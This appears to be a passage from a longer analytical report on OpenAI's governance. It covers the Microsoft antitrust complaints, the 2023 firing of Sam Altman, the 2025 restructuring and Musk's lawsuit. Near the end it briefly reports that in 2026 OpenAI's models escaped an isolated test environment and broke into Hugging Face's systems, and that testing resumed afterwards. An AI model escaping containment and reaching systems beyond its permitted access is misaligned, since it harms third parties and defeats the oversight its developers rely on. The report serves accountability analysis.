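These are real examples of a company competing with its largest investor. The Apple deal is a weaker example than Microsoft suggested, because Microsoft seems to have been content for it to go ahead. Independence would have mattered most in a case like the collaboration OpenAI dropped in 2023, which would have helped one of Microsoft's competitors.

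Castro claimed more broadly that AI changes so quickly that "any dominance is short-lived". The exclusivity central to the complaints did prove temporary. Microsoft gave it up in April 2026 and stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the products it resold, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). No authority had ordered the change. OpenAI's need for more computing power than Microsoft could supply explains much of it, although open inquiries on both sides of the Atlantic also gave Microsoft a reason not to insist on its rights.

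### The private lawsuits

In October 2025, a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over ChatGPT's prices, in a case that did not require Microsoft to control OpenAI. The *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* alleged that a secretive agreement had let Microsoft limit the computing power available to a direct competitor, and that this had inflated ChatGPT's prices from the start. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Hit with Antitrust Lawsuit Over AI Pricing and OpenAI Deal* (2025) identifies the agreement as OpenAI's exclusive cloud contract with Microsoft. The subscribers claimed that during a price war in February 2025, ChatGPT cost 100 to 200 times as much as competing services per token, the fragment of text by which AI companies measure use.

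Miller (2026) reported in *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* that Microsoft called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative at a hearing in April 2026. This argument has some merit. To connect the contract to a subscriber's bill, the plaintiffs had to show that the contract caused a shortage of computing power, that the shortage was worse than the worldwide lack of chips alone would have caused, and that OpenAI raised its prices as a result.

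Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to send the dispute to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. He ruled on what the plaintiffs pleaded, without hearing evidence on whether the exclusive contract raised prices, so the dismissal does little to support Microsoft's claim that the partnership helped competition.

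Musk's suit may still produce a ruling on the partnership. After Musk lost the charity claims at trial, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, issued an order that could bring his antitrust claims before the court. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubted that the claims would get far, given her earlier scepticism and the defence Microsoft offered at trial.

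## What the crisis showed about nonprofit control of an AI lab

At trial, Musk lost claims based on charity law, which is separate from antitrust law. A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, as an ordinary company does. Usually only another director or a state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties to the charity's purpose, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter.

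In May 2023, six months before the board fired him, Altman testified to Congress that "the Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors." Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quoted this testimony. Most directors had to be independent, which meant holding no equity in OpenAI. Under rules from 2019, a director with a financial stake could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

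The board's independence from investors mattered partly because OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious competitor comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and start helping. Investors could lose a great deal if OpenAI kept that promise, and if they had the votes, they would probably replace any directors who tried to keep it.

The directors did not run the lab day to day, so their strongest power was choosing the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

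### The case against nonprofit control

Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, argued in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Questioning OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*, that Microsoft and employees with a stake in the company had overturned the board's decision, so "for-profit forces defeated the nonprofit forces". Altman made a similar point on a podcast, saying that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. According to California Insider, he added at the trial that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors.

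The crisis shows that a nonprofit cannot govern a commercial AI lab only if the board's decision to fire Sam Altman failed because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and on staff who could leave, rather than because of how the directors handled it. It would also have to be true that an ordinary corporate board would have had a better chance in the same position.

### How the directors handled the firing

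The directors had a serious reason to act. Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with its competitor Anthropic's, and she said Altman then lied to other directors to try to remove her.

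Sutskever had similar complaints, which he sent in a 52-page memo to the independent directors only, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, as CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts. Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. If the directors were right, though, they could not do their job, because a board that cannot trust its chief executive's reports cannot supervise safety or anything else.

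They explained almost none of this at the time. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers about their reasons, and he called the affair "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. Toner gave her first long public account six months later. The staff letter attacked "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman", and Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive only three days earlier, was the first to sign it, according to The Verge.

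The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents. They attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, as Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. The lawyers also found that the directors had "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that "his conduct did not mandate removal". The directors had not expected the firing to destabilize the company, and they had given Altman no chance to answer their concerns.

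These findings confirm that the board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but fault how it did so. Whether the directors were right to dismiss him is less clear. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing obliges it to. The summary did not explain what had destroyed the trust, and OpenAI released it on the day it announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

Better preparation would have carried risks too. Altman and Brockman sat on the board, so discussing the plan openly would have warned them. McCauley testified that after the firing the directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Still, the directors could have prepared a public explanation and chosen a successor who was sure to support them. Without either, employees had little to weigh against Altman's version of events.

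### Whether any board would have lost

Perhaps no preparation would have been enough. Few companies of any kind could survive the departure of nearly all their staff, and OpenAI's employees had places to go besides Microsoft. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of anyone who left, according to Fortune (2023). On this view, neither the board's charitable status nor the identity of OpenAI's largest investor made much difference.

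Different evidence would support each explanation:

- **The directors' conduct.** Employees who learned the board's reasons that weekend would have been readier to accept the firing. Internal messages might show whether they were.
- **Dependence on Microsoft.** Records would show directors giving way over computing power or unpaid money, or employees signing the letter because of Microsoft's offer.
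- **The power of the workforce.** A similar revolt would succeed at a laboratory with no dominant investor, or against an ordinary corporate board.

Nothing closely similar has happened at another leading AI laboratory, and the testimony is mixed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the staff letter only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to put safety first. Microsoft's offer thus pushed at least one employee to support Altman for reasons unrelated to wanting a job at Microsoft. However, she is a single witness, and Musk's lawyers called her. Other employees were threatening to resign before Microsoft had offered them anything, which weighs against her account.

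The board's silence probably explains why opposition was nearly unanimous. The crisis is evidence that legal control of a laboratory gives a board little power when almost everyone who works there is prepared to leave. It is much weaker evidence about nonprofit boards in general, since this one made mistakes that another might avoid.

### Employees and suppliers with a share in the profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives a broader reason to expect such structures to fail. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small shareholders. If a bidder offers a high price for such a company, planning to run it more profitably and less responsibly, even shareholders who dislike the plan tend to sell, because none of them has enough votes to affect the outcome. Directors who want to stay in charge therefore drop the company's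 social commitments before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift, and they propose remedies that would take power away from shareholders.

OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same when they designed their boards. But young companies are short of cash, so they pay scarce researchers, and sometimes suppliers such as Microsoft, partly with a stake in future profits. The chapter calls these people and firms "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power. OpenAI had protected its board from investors' votes but not from this kind of pressure. The chapter concludes that corporate governance tools will keep failing for this reason, and that a public benefit corporation would probably not have prevented the drift either.

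The point about exposure fits the crisis well, but it is doubtful that a stake in the profits made the employees revolt. By the chapter's own reasoning, employees who receive only a salary prefer a stable company to a risky one. Dismissing a popular chief executive without warning made the company less stable, so salaried employees might have revolted too.

Equity also doesn't reliably decide what people will do. Fortune reported that some former employees asked a court to hear their argument that OpenAI was betraying its nonprofit mission. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier given up his equity to stay free to criticize the company. But they were far fewer than the more than 700 employees who signed the staff letter, and they had already left. The chapter also presents its account of the five days as speculation. It makes a good case that boards should worry about employees and suppliers,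 but it does not show that governance tools must fail.

It considers two remedies. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety targets, or it could issue bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its social purpose. But such share awards usually run for three years, and some dangers may take longer to appear. Someone also has to measure safety, and a board that has drifted from its mission would be a poor judge. The bonds need lenders willing to lose money for the mission, and there may not be many.

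### Charity enforcement or public regulation

Weissman wanted California's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI still served a charitable purpose and, if it did not, to dissolve the nonprofit, with its assets going to a new foundation. He pointed to Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that became a commercial company and eventually paid about $3 billion to health foundations. Not for Private Gain instead asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge. It argued that attorneys general can enforce a charity's duty to the public, but that in a public benefit corporation only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit.

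Charity law works best against slow, formal changes. An attorney general can block a restructuring or stop a charity from selling its assets for less than they are worth. But an attorney general could have done little in November 2023, because no court could have ordered OpenAI's employees to stay in their jobs.

Toner and McCauley drew a different conclusion in The Economist in May 2024, writing that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." Public regulation has one clear advantage over charity law. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, a safety law would still have applied to their work, but OpenAI's charitable duties would not.

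Antitrust enforcement could make a laboratory less dependent on one supplier of money and computing power, but it would not make the staff less powerful, because more competing laboratories would give them more places to go.

### The 2025 restructuring

The attorneys general did use charity law when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's Rob Bonta said his office had negotiated extensively and won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. A report by staff of two advocacy groups lists 20 concessions in all (Not For Private Gain, 2026). The most important requires the new company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require the company to halt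 the release of a model. The nonprofit must also approve any change to the company's mission and any sale of its main assets.

Before the restructuring, the mission came first in every decision. The nonprofit gave up much of that authority and received a stake that Common Dreams initially put at $130 billion, against $135 billion for Microsoft. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held equity and rights to shares worth about $167 billion by the end of 2025 and had given about $41 million in grants that year. Weissman again called for the nonprofit's dissolution and said there had been "no evidence whatsoever" since November 2023 of it exerting control.

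### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk's trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit was three years (Fortune, 2026). The jurors therefore did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes.

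That left Schizer's main criticism unanswered. He had testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in both the 2023 Microsoft deal and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether there was any part of its mission the nonprofit could not afford with a stake worth about $200 billion. Schizer replied that it could have had more. Both points may be true, but a charity's directors have a duty to get fair value for its assets however rich it is.

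### Whether the nonprofit still uses its safety powers

The September 2026 report from Not For Private Gain examined how the nonprofit had used the powers it kept. The main occasion to use them came that summer, when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the nonprofit's safety committee about these warnings.

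The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no resistance. His testimony is some evidence against Weissman's claim that the nonprofit's powers go unused, but it leaves unclear how long the delays lasted or how much they cost. Delaying a product is also a much smaller challenge to management than dismissing the chief executive.

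The report found no sign that the committee of part-time directors had its own staff. It also objected that every director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI partly addressed this on 9 September, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards, according to OpenAI Report Card, a critical review of the year since the restructuring.

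OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, days before news that 42 state attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users, data and children, as Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. The September report asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's power over the company's directors, and its safety committee's contractual rights, would continue after the listing. A listing would add the small, scattered shareholders described in Hart and Zingales's theory to the employees and suppliers who already have a stake in OpenAI's profits.
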